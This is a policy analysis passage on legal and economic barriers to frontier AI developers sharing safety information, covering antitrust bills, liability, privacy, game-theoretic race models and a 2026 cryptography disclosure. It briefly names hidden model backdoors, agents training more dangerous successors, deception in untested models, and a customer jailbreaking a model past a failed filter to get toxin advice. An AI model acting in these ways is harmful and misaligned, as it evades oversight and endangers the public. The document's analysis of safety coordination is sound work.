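| AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes | Research agents that train a more dangerous successor |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries | A hidden backdoor in a model |

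The list covers deception inside an untested model more clearly than the FMF's agreement does, but it leaves out many harms that developers study, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions. The bill would not have protected OpenAI and Anthropic for the part of their 2025 tests that covered this behavior, though they ran those tests without any protection.

The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, or that agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce one. In both cases safety must be the "exclusive purpose", though the bill's definition allows an insubstantial part of the activity to serve another purpose. A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable controls to limit other uses.

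The bill makes the exemption an affirmative defense, so a company that is sued would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. This discourages abuse, but a lawsuit could go on for some time before the exemption ended it, so cautious lawyers might still want to review every call. The exemption would be especially hard to prove for work against distillation, because companies that stop others from copying their models protect their profits as well as national security. A plaintiff could argue that the commercial purpose was more than insubstantial.

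Companies planning a joint delay would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They could start the delay as soon as they had sent the notice, without waiting for approval. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their defense, or if their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, the government might argue that a delay by American companies would let a Chinese developer take the lead with a less secure model.

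Two details weaken the safeguards. The bill denies protection for price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts only when companies exchange information or assistance, not when they jointly delay a product. The notice would also be secret, so customers and smaller rivals, who would be best placed to notice a false justification, might never learn why a product was late or which companies had agreed to hold it back. The bill could instead let the department publish the fact and length of each delay while withholding technical details.

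Representative Bob Latta, one of the House sponsors, had offered an earlier version in June. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* shows that the June version would have protected exchanges of information meant to coordinate strategies for delay. The July bill also protects the agreement to delay itself.

The House version of the bill has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors but has seen no action since its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2026). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. Congress does not appear to have enacted one.

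### The case against an exemption

Antitrust relief became harder to win politically after Amodei's September essay tied it to a slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion, but in October the administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. From the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

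The critics have a good historical example. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint program on pollution controls to delay developing and installing them. The companies had presented the program as cooperation for the public good. As long as no carmaker tried to get ahead, none had to fear that a rival's cleaner car would make its own look bad. AI developers could similarly agree on a modest set of safeguards and call anything stricter unnecessary.

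A slowdown could also protect companies that are already ahead. If the leaders agreed to stop at today's level of capability, a newcomer would have to give up its chance to overtake them or risk looking reckless. Smaller developers would have little influence over the terms if the leaders negotiated them first. The July bill covers small companies, which is an advantage over the FMF's closed membership, but they would benefit little if no one invited them to cooperate.

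Most of the experts whom the Chamber of Commerce surveyed opposed an antitrust exemption and thought existing law could handle legitimate cooperation, though many wanted guidance. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the panel and the question, and the answers are anonymous. The question was about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so the answers are weak evidence against protecting the exchange of jailbreaks.

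Congress could protect information sharing and assistance separately from joint delays. The strongest objections concern joint delays, which can deprive customers of products and are hard to distinguish from ordinary collusion. Sharing technical warnings threatens competition much less, and even the Trump administration promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. A bill limited to information and assistance would not protect a joint pause, but it would have a better chance of passing.

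The agencies could act sooner by issuing a statement on AI like their 2014 statement. This would also test how much developers use antitrust law as an excuse for not sharing safety information. If their lawyers are the main obstacle, employees would likely call their counterparts at other companies more often once regulators had said plainly that they may. If the calls remain rare, the companies probably have other reasons for not making them.

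## Liability, confidentiality and privacy

Even with clear antitrust guidance, company lawyers would have other reasons to object to sharing safety information. The Frontier Model Forum lists legal liability among the fears that discourage sharing, and one document can create several kinds of legal exposure.

Suppose that in March a developer's safety engineer writes an internal memo reporting that a customer got the company's model to give working advice on producing a toxin, and that the filter that should have blocked the answer failed. The memo contains the prompts, the customer's account details and the engineer's theory of why the filter failed. The company sends copies to a rival and to CAISI. In June the customer poisons several people, and in September the victims sue.

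### The memo as evidence

To win a negligence suit, the victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the failure contributed to their injuries. This is much easier if they can prove the developer knew of the danger, and the memo shows that it knew three months before the poisoning.

A real case in California depends on similar evidence. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June but had not told the police. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the victims' complaints allege that the company's investigators decided the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the police. They also allege that the company's global affairs team overruled the investigators.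 The province is suing too. In *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, the lawyer Kyla Lee explains that the province's claim rests on what the company knew beforehand.

OpenAI's assessment became central to the lawsuits even though the company had not shared it. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, a court can order a company to produce internal records whether or not it has shared them. The National Law Review expects plaintiffs in a group of ChatGPT cases in California to ask for safety evaluations and records of staged attacks. Discovery can also reach beyond safety records. In a copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal and 88 million logs of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

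The toxin memo therefore creates a legal risk for the developer from the day the engineer writes it, and sharing it adds less risk than a cautious lawyer might think. Sharing still adds some, because the victims could learn of the memo from the rival's files, and the company could no longer dismiss it as one engineer's worry if senior staff had approved sending it.

The memo would also have to concern a similar danger to help in a case. In a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, Judge Richard Seeborg observed that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others (reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*).

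### What the rival must do

A company generally has no duty to protect strangers from a competitor's product, but it must take reasonable care with its own. Once it reads a competitor's memo about a weakness in the competitor's filter, it knows that its own filter may have the same weakness. If it does nothing and someone exploits the weakness, the victims can use the date of the memo's arrival to show when the company was warned. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company never receive such warnings.

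A developer gets limited protection from liability by avoiding safety warnings from rivals. The California Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991) that a manufacturer can be strictly liable for failing to warn of risks that were knowable from the best scientific knowledge of the time. If courts treat a chatbot as a product, a developer could be liable for failing to warn of a well-known kind of jailbreak even if no rival had told the developer about it. A confidential warning about a new kind of jailbreak would affect liability more, because the risk might not have been knowable otherwise.

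It is less clear whether the rival must act against the customer named in the memo. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the same court required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient has threatened. The court relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and a company that only receives a name has no such relationship with the customer. If the rival finds that the customer also has an account with it, the rival's position is more like OpenAI's before Tumbler Ridge. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called it unacceptable for companies to decide by themselves whether to report such concerns, according to the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC.

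### Trade secrets and legal privilege

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 treats information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a company loses its rights in a secret if it discloses it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Sharing under a confidentiality agreement normally avoids this, so the legal risk is low for a formal exchange and higher for a quick call between researchers.

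Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A memo that an engineer writes to get a filter repaired was probably never privileged, so the company wouldn't waive privilege by sending it.

The risk is greater if the company's lawyers commissioned the memo. Showing a privileged document to outsiders usually ends the privilege, and most federal appeals courts won't let a company that has shown one to the government withhold it from private plaintiffs. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took this position in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012).

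A report may also never qualify for protection. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing, mainly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. The bank had also given the report to about 50 employees and four regulators. A developer can reduce this risk by writing a separate technical warning that leaves out its lawyers' opinions.

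### The customer's account and conversations

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars some communications providers from disclosing what their users write, with exceptions for consent and certain emergencies. Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind, and whether it covers chatbots is unsettled. If it does, the developer sharing the toxin memo could give the customer's account details to a rival more freely than to CAISI, because the act restricts the disclosure of such records mainly when the recipient is a government. The conversations themselves would have stronger protection against disclosure to either.

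OpenAI cited the act to try to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations under seal. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT and rejected its "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The ruling makes the act look like a weaker barrier to sharing, but it concerned court records and doesn't establish that a company may send private conversations to competitors.

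Companies might rely on their users' consent to share their data. In August 2026 OpenAI argued in a privacy suit that its users had agreed to a policy letting it disclose their prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that other users are suing because outside companies reviewed millions of conversations, allegedly without consent. Under Europe's stricter General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a lawful reason to share personal data, may share only what is necessary, and can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

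Privacy law is a small obstacle to sharing vulnerabilities but a serious one to sharing threat information, especially about a suspect who may turn out to be harmless. A rival developer needs the prompts, but not the customer's name, to test its own filter. It does need names, payment details or internet addresses to find the same customer on its own service.

### The copy at CAISI

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so the victims or a journalist could request the memo from CAISI. The act exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this covers information a company keeps private in practice, at least if the government promised to keep it private too. A developer that gets such a promise before sending the memo has a good chance of keeping it from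 the public. Some risk remains, and Meserole asked in June for clearer rules on when material that companies volunteer may become public.

Recently the government has tended to be too secretive. On October 30, 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found about the White House's unpublished testing framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists the records, which include the seven-page framework. The government relied partly on exemptions for classified information and internal deliberations. Protection for a developer's memo would depend mainly on the commercial exemption, so this case is only weak evidence of what would happen to such a memo.

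A more realistic worry is that CAISI will pass the memo to other agencies it works with, some of which could act against the company. Officials might also want to warn foreign institutes. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) sorts information into what institutes should share by default, what they should judge case by case and what they should share only within a strong, trusting relationship, partly because leaks could spread dangerous capabilities and damage relations with industry. The Fable 5 case showed developers how quickly officials can act on such information.

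### Export controls and investors

Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Frontier developers employ many foreign nationals, so a memo sent from one California developer to another could be an illegal export. Most accounts of a failed filter contain no controlled technology, but one that includes working instructions for producing a listed toxin might. The rules on technology for "intrusion software" exempt the disclosure of a vulnerability to people who can fix it, but that exemption does not cover toxins. A developer reporting a failure could send only the prompts, although the rival would then find it harder to judge how serious the failure was.

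The memo could also contradict what a company tells its investors. The best precedent is a fraud suit that investors brought against Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed the suit to proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. But the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence doesn't violate the main securities fraud rule unless it makes another statement misleading. A developer that warns a rival about a grave failure is therefore at risk mainly if it calls such failures hypothetical in its filings.

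### How liability can encourage sharing

A company can also be liable in negligence for ignoring information. American courts treat a departure from common safety practice as evidence of carelessness, but not as proof. Following common practice doesn't always protect a company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tug owners supplied radios, but a federal appeals court still held the owner of these two liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

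AI developers could face the same argument about safety warnings. If the forum's members routinely read one another's warnings and test their own models within days, a member that left the toxin memo unread would struggle to convince a jury that it had been careful. A developer outside the forum would have to explain what it had done instead. This pressure is probably still weak, because the forum has published so little about how its members handle warnings that the common practice is hard to establish.

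The law gives companies more reason to receive warnings than to send them. A developer that ignores a warning may have to compensate people harmed by its own model, but it usually owes nothing to people harmed by a rival's model if it fails to warn that rival. Developers will send warnings mainly if they expect useful ones in return or want to show a jury or regulator that they act responsibly.

Liability should encourage sharing when a flaw is cheap to fix and nobody has been hurt, because the developer can repair its filter, warn others and later use the memo to show that it took care. Fear of liability is likely to prevent sharing if the company knew of the flaw for months and did nothing, if victims are already preparing to sue, or if the only remedy is to withdraw a profitable model. In these cases the memo would mostly help plaintiffs, and lawyers may discourage staff from writing it.

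A stricter liability rule could weaken this fear. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make developers liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault or compliance with industry practice. Victims would no longer need to prove that the company had been careless, so writing and sharing a memo would add less to the company's legal risk. The company would also have a strong reason to learn from others how to prevent the harm. But the memo could still help victims prove that the model had caused their injuries.

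### Protecting the warning

The most promising protections cover the copy that a company shares and leave the original evidence available to victims. For example, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send analyses of their mistakes to specialist organizations. Plaintiffs generally can't use these analyses in court, but they can still use patients' medical records. An equivalent law for AI would keep the rival's copy of the toxin memo out of the lawsuit, but the court could still order the developer to hand over its own copy and the customer's conversations. Warning the rival would therefore neither increase nor reduce the developer's liability for the filter's failure.

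The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 similarly protects certain material that companies voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security. It exempts the material from FOIA and bars anyone from using the submitted copy directly in a civil suit without the company's consent, if the company acted in good faith. CAISI is not part of that department, so a memo sent to CAISI would not qualify.

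Current proposals fill only part of this gap. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends the 2015 cybersecurity act as a model. The U.S. Senate bill from July would not limit how victims could use shared information, and its FOIA exemption covers only what companies tell the Justice Department about planned joint delays. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the same month, would better protect material sent to the government. It would create a confidential way to report critical safety incidents and exempt outside assessors' reports from FOIA, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk.

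Removing identifying details does not make a warning less useful to a recipient who only needs to test a filter. It is less effective at hiding which company sent the warning, because the forum is so small that an engineer who reads the model's answers could often guess which member made the model.

Safe harbors differ mainly in what they excuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes rules that can give lower penalties or immunity to companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. A legislature could limit such a rule to regulators' fines and leave victims free to sue.

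Other proposals would further limit developers' liability for the harm itself. Ball (2025) proposes protecting developers certified by approved private bodies from tort claims over customers' misuse. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April would limit suits over disasters if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Either proposal could defeat the poisoning victims' suit even if the developer had carelessly ignored its engineer's memo. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues instead for liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbor.

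Victims have good reason to distrust even the narrower protections. In Florida, a hospital cited the 2005 patient safety act to withhold incident reports from the family of a woman who had suffered a catastrophic brain injury. The state's supreme court ruled against the hospital in 2017 because Florida law already required it to keep those reports. An AI developer could label embarrassing documents as safety warnings to withhold them. A law could prevent this by protecting only what a company writes to share, and by requiring the company to tell the court that the original document exists.

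A court can keep dangerous details secret without hiding the company's conduct. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Corley refused to seal all the shooter's conversations. She ordered most of them released on December 8 but let the parties keep advice on explosives and other weapons under seal. A judge in the poisoning case could likewise withhold the toxin instructions but release the date of the memo, the names of its recipients and the record of what they did next.

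## Why a developer might withhold, and when sharing adds risk

Legal protection can make a warning less risky to send, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to send one. Writing up a flaw takes engineers' time, and a rival that fixes the flaw becomes a stronger competitor. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps show when a company would share anyway.

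### Two firms and a fix

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each found a fix that the other lacks. Sharing a fix lowers the sharer's payoff by 2, through staff time and lost advantage, and raises the receiver's by 5. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets −2 by sharing and 0 by withholding. A gains 2 by withholding whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore withhold and get 0, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shared. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to share wouldn't solve it unless someone could enforce the promise, because each company would still gain 2 by breaking it.

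The companies have more reason to share if they keep finding new fixes. Suppose each shares until the other withholds, and after that never shares again. A company that withholds gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 3 in every later round. If it values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now, the later losses add up to 3*d* + 3*d*² + 3*d*³ + … = 3*d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 2 when *d* is 0.4 or more. Both companies can then go on sharing, but they may not, because if each expects the other to withhold forever, neither gains by sharing first.

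Impatience and any chance that the exchange will end both lower *d*. A developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals within a year has little use for their future fixes.

The calculation also assumes that each company notices at once when the other withholds, which is unrealistic because A usually doesn't know what B has found. If A takes two rounds to notice, B can withhold twice before it loses anything, and *d* has to be at least 0.63. If A takes three, *d* has to be at least 0.74. A body like the Frontier Model Forum could help by counting what each member contributes. A low count wouldn't prove that a member was hiding something, but it would give the others a reason to ask.

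### When a rival's accident hurts both

Now suppose that an accident with B's model would also hurt A, perhaps because customers would lose confidence in all AI or lawmakers would restrict every developer. If, for example, A would lose 60 from the accident and sharing its fix made the accident five percentage points less likely, sharing would save A 3 on average.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
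| **A shares** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A withholds** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Sharing now reduces A's payoff by 2 but prevents a loss of 3, so A comes out ahead by 1 whatever B does. It doesn't need to trust B or expect anything in return.

But a company can also profit from a rival's trouble. An accident at B might drive some of B's customers to A. If preventing it cost A an average of 2 in lost business, A's saving would drop from 3 to 1 and sharing would no longer be worthwhile. The Fable 5 case was closer to this, since only Anthropic had to take models offline and its competitors kept selling theirs. Companies therefore have a stronger self-interested reason to share warnings about disasters that would discredit the whole industry than about failures that would embarrass only one company.

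### Lessons from computer security

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, presents an economic model of the same problem among companies that defend ordinary computer systems. Each firm chooses how much to spend on security while learning from the others. Sharing lets a firm reach the same level of security for less money, but each firm responds by spending less, so overall security may rise or fall. Without some further incentive, each firm also tries to take the others' information and give none of its own, as in the first table.

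An AI developer that expects its rivals to warn it about jailbreaks may spend less on finding them itself. If all developers do this, a jailbreak could go unnoticed for longer than it would without sharing.

Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose were more optimistic in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. Better security attracts customers. In the model, investment and sharing reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more to large firms and to firms whose products are close substitutes.

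The two models may apply to different kinds of information. A finished fix can replace a company's own work, as Gordon and his co-authors feared, while a better testing method makes each hour of that work more productive.

Gal-Or and Ghose's results suggest that frontier developers should gain a lot from sharing, because they are large and many of their customers could easily switch between models. But customers can reward good security only if they notice it, and few can judge how well a chatbot resists jailbreaks. Some of the firms' gain in Gal-Or and Ghose's economic model also comes from weaker price competition, which isn't good for customers.

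Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, and identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each factor has a counterpart in the first example.

| Factor | In the example | What could improve it |
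|---|---|---|
| High trust | Confidence that the other company will share | A record of useful past exchanges |
| Shared upside | The 3 that each gets if both share | More valuable fixes |
| Low exposure | The loss of 2 from sharing alone | Limits on how recipients may use information |
| Low advantage | The 5 from withholding while the other shares | Excluding companies that only receive |
| Shared downside | The 0 that each gets if both withhold | Accidents or rules that would hurt every developer |

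Trust alone can't solve the first example in a single round, because A does better by withholding even if it is certain that B will share. Trust matters once the advantage from withholding is small. Suppose a company that withholds can use only part of what it receives, so it gets 2 instead of 5. A now prefers to share if B shares, since it gets 3 rather than 2, but still prefers to withhold if B withholds. A should share if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will.

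The forum's permitted-use rules reduce exposure, but fear of antitrust law, which developers often give as a reason for not sharing, increases it.

### Racing to the precipice

In these models, the worst a company can do with shared information is take it without giving anything back. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (technical report 2013, journal version 2016), presents a different model, in which information can make a disaster more likely.

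In one model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Choosing a higher safety level therefore helps protect everyone but lowers the team's own chance of winning.

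A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The paper compares three levels of information. With no information, teams know only the range of possible capabilities. With private information, each team also knows its own capability. With public information, each team knows the capabilities of all teams.

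In the public case, suppose there are two teams, and the leader's capability exceeds the other's by *L*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the trailing team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *L*. Its payoff would then be just under *s* − *L*, compared with (1 − *e*) × *s* if it stayed behind, where *e* is its enmity. Overtaking is better for it if *e* × *s* is greater than *L*, so the leader can't choose a safety level above *L*/*e* without giving it a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, that limits the leader to a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster, while a leader with a lead of 1 could be perfectly safe.

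With private information, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + *e*). With no information, both teams choose a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by 2*e*. No level can exceed 1. The next table applies these formulas to two races and averages the results over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Race between two teams | No information | Private | Public |
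|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages are the chances of disaster. The first race fits the paper's best-known conclusion, stated in its abstract, that danger increases the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities. In the second race, danger rises when each team learns its own capability but falls again when teams learn each other's, so the conclusion is too broad even for the paper's own model. Throughout the model, however, teams with no information about capabilities are at least as safe as teams with either kind.

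A team that knows nothing about where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Once two teams know they are nearly level, each can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. But a team that knows it has a large lead can see that it has time to be careful. "Racing to the Precipice" also found that additional teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

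In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that knowing rivals' capabilities can reduce the danger in some races and increase it in others. Eoghan Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), considered a leader that shares its technology with rivals that are behind if they agree not to race, much as countries without nuclear weapons have received help with nuclear power. Sharing even a dangerous capability this way could make everyone safer, if the leader can check that the others keep the agreement.

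Armstrong and his co-authors also assumed that teams know the true odds. In practice, teams can be badly wrong about them. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, which helped speed up the American program. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a few. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it might become more careful if it learned the truth. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended, among other strategies, correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development.

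### Capability and protection

The race model is a reason to be careful with news about capabilities, such as test scores, training methods and release dates, but not to withhold a safety fix. Suppose the two teams share a technique that halves the speed they lose for each unit of safety. The leader can then adopt twice as much safety before the other team would want to overtake it. In both races in the table, the chance of disaster with public information drops from 42% to 23%, and neither team has learned anything new about the other's capability.

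The improvement would be smaller if the companies used some of the benefit to take other risks, such as releasing a more powerful model sooner. Gordon and his co-authors found a similar problem with security spending.

Some safety findings also reveal how far a developer has progressed. If a developer warns its rivals that an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in software, they know to check their own models, but they also learn that the ability is achievable and that they may be behind. The developer could reveal less by sending them the test and a description of its planned safeguards, without the model's score or release date. Government testers could see the score without passing it on. Without those details, however, the rivals would have to decide for themselves how urgent the warning was.

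### Information that is dangerous in itself

A working recipe for a toxin is dangerous even if no one is racing. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom called this an information hazard, which he defined as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The risk depends on how fast defenders can respond. A jailbreak loses most of its danger once developers block it, which may take days, but a weakness in a widely used encryption method stays dangerous until people replace the method in many systems, which takes years.

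On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses of this kind while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

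Different people learned very different amounts.

| Who | What they learned |
|---|---|
| The NSA and CAISI | The developers' progress, in private talks that began by summer |
| Cloudflare, which protects many websites | Enough for its chief executive to call the matter serious |
| Operators of the most sensitive US government networks | Which encryption methods to remove and what to use instead |
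| The public | That weaknesses exist, but not in which algorithms |

The first row comes from VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). He reports that Google also told the government about such work, though to a lesser extent. He says the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and strengthened safeguards to stop customers from using their models to develop similar attacks. They did not say whether they had shared their methods with each other.

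On December 2 the NSA urged operators of sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, and eight technology companies backed the switch the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. An organization can replace an old algorithm without knowing how to break it, so the government could share much of the protection without revealing the attack.

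### Which findings to publish

Anthropic had published other discoveries about cryptography earlier in the year. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from July, described a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30 the company published theoretical results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption. Before publishing, it showed the results to outside cryptographers and the US government, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

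These cases suggest that it is sensible to publish an attack if it threatens nothing in use, and otherwise to tell people who can help with the defense. The December findings concerned deployed cryptography, so it made sense to withhold the methods. It is harder to say whether the companies and the government should have named the algorithms.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the harm of withholding details of a security discovery. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, complains that the public had to rely on rumors and clues while those who knew the details were, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. One specialist inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted operators to remove that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption. Another heard from a source that one such curve had been broken, in the cryptographer's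 technical sense of the word. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to hurried upgrades that take important systems offline.

The guesses may be wrong, but they show how protective advice can reveal part of what it is meant to hide. Attackers can read the NSA's guidance too. If they can narrow the weakness down to one family of algorithms, keeping the name secret hinders them less, while ordinary organizations still don't know which systems to upgrade first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes experts struggling that week to judge the threat from mixed messages, and a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin.

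Risk also arises when several developers hold the same dangerous information and each decides alone whether to publish it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If publication would be a mistake and each developer has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 19% with two developers and 41% with five. Deciding together beforehand reduces this risk. In this case Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

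### The pause in research

The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the New York Times story from December 3 that described the request. The companies' joint statement two days later didn't mention a pause.

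*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who say that Google had also paused. They also say the NSA was considering rules under which it would see significant findings first and researchers doing sensitive work would need American security clearances. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, and VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

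There is a reasonable case for a short pause. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and no one can steal a method that the company hasn't developed. A delay of a few weeks could be worthwhile if it gives the company time to secure its existing findings.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people can trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it. If researchers stop looking for weaknesses, the weaknesses remain, and defenders know less about which systems to replace. She also doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies, so a pause in America wouldn't stop an adversary from finding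 the same thing. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field's growth, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

The facts support her second point. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a third probably could too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption until the first half of 2027, and a presidential order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving theirs. A rival could easily rediscover the attack before most defenders have finished.

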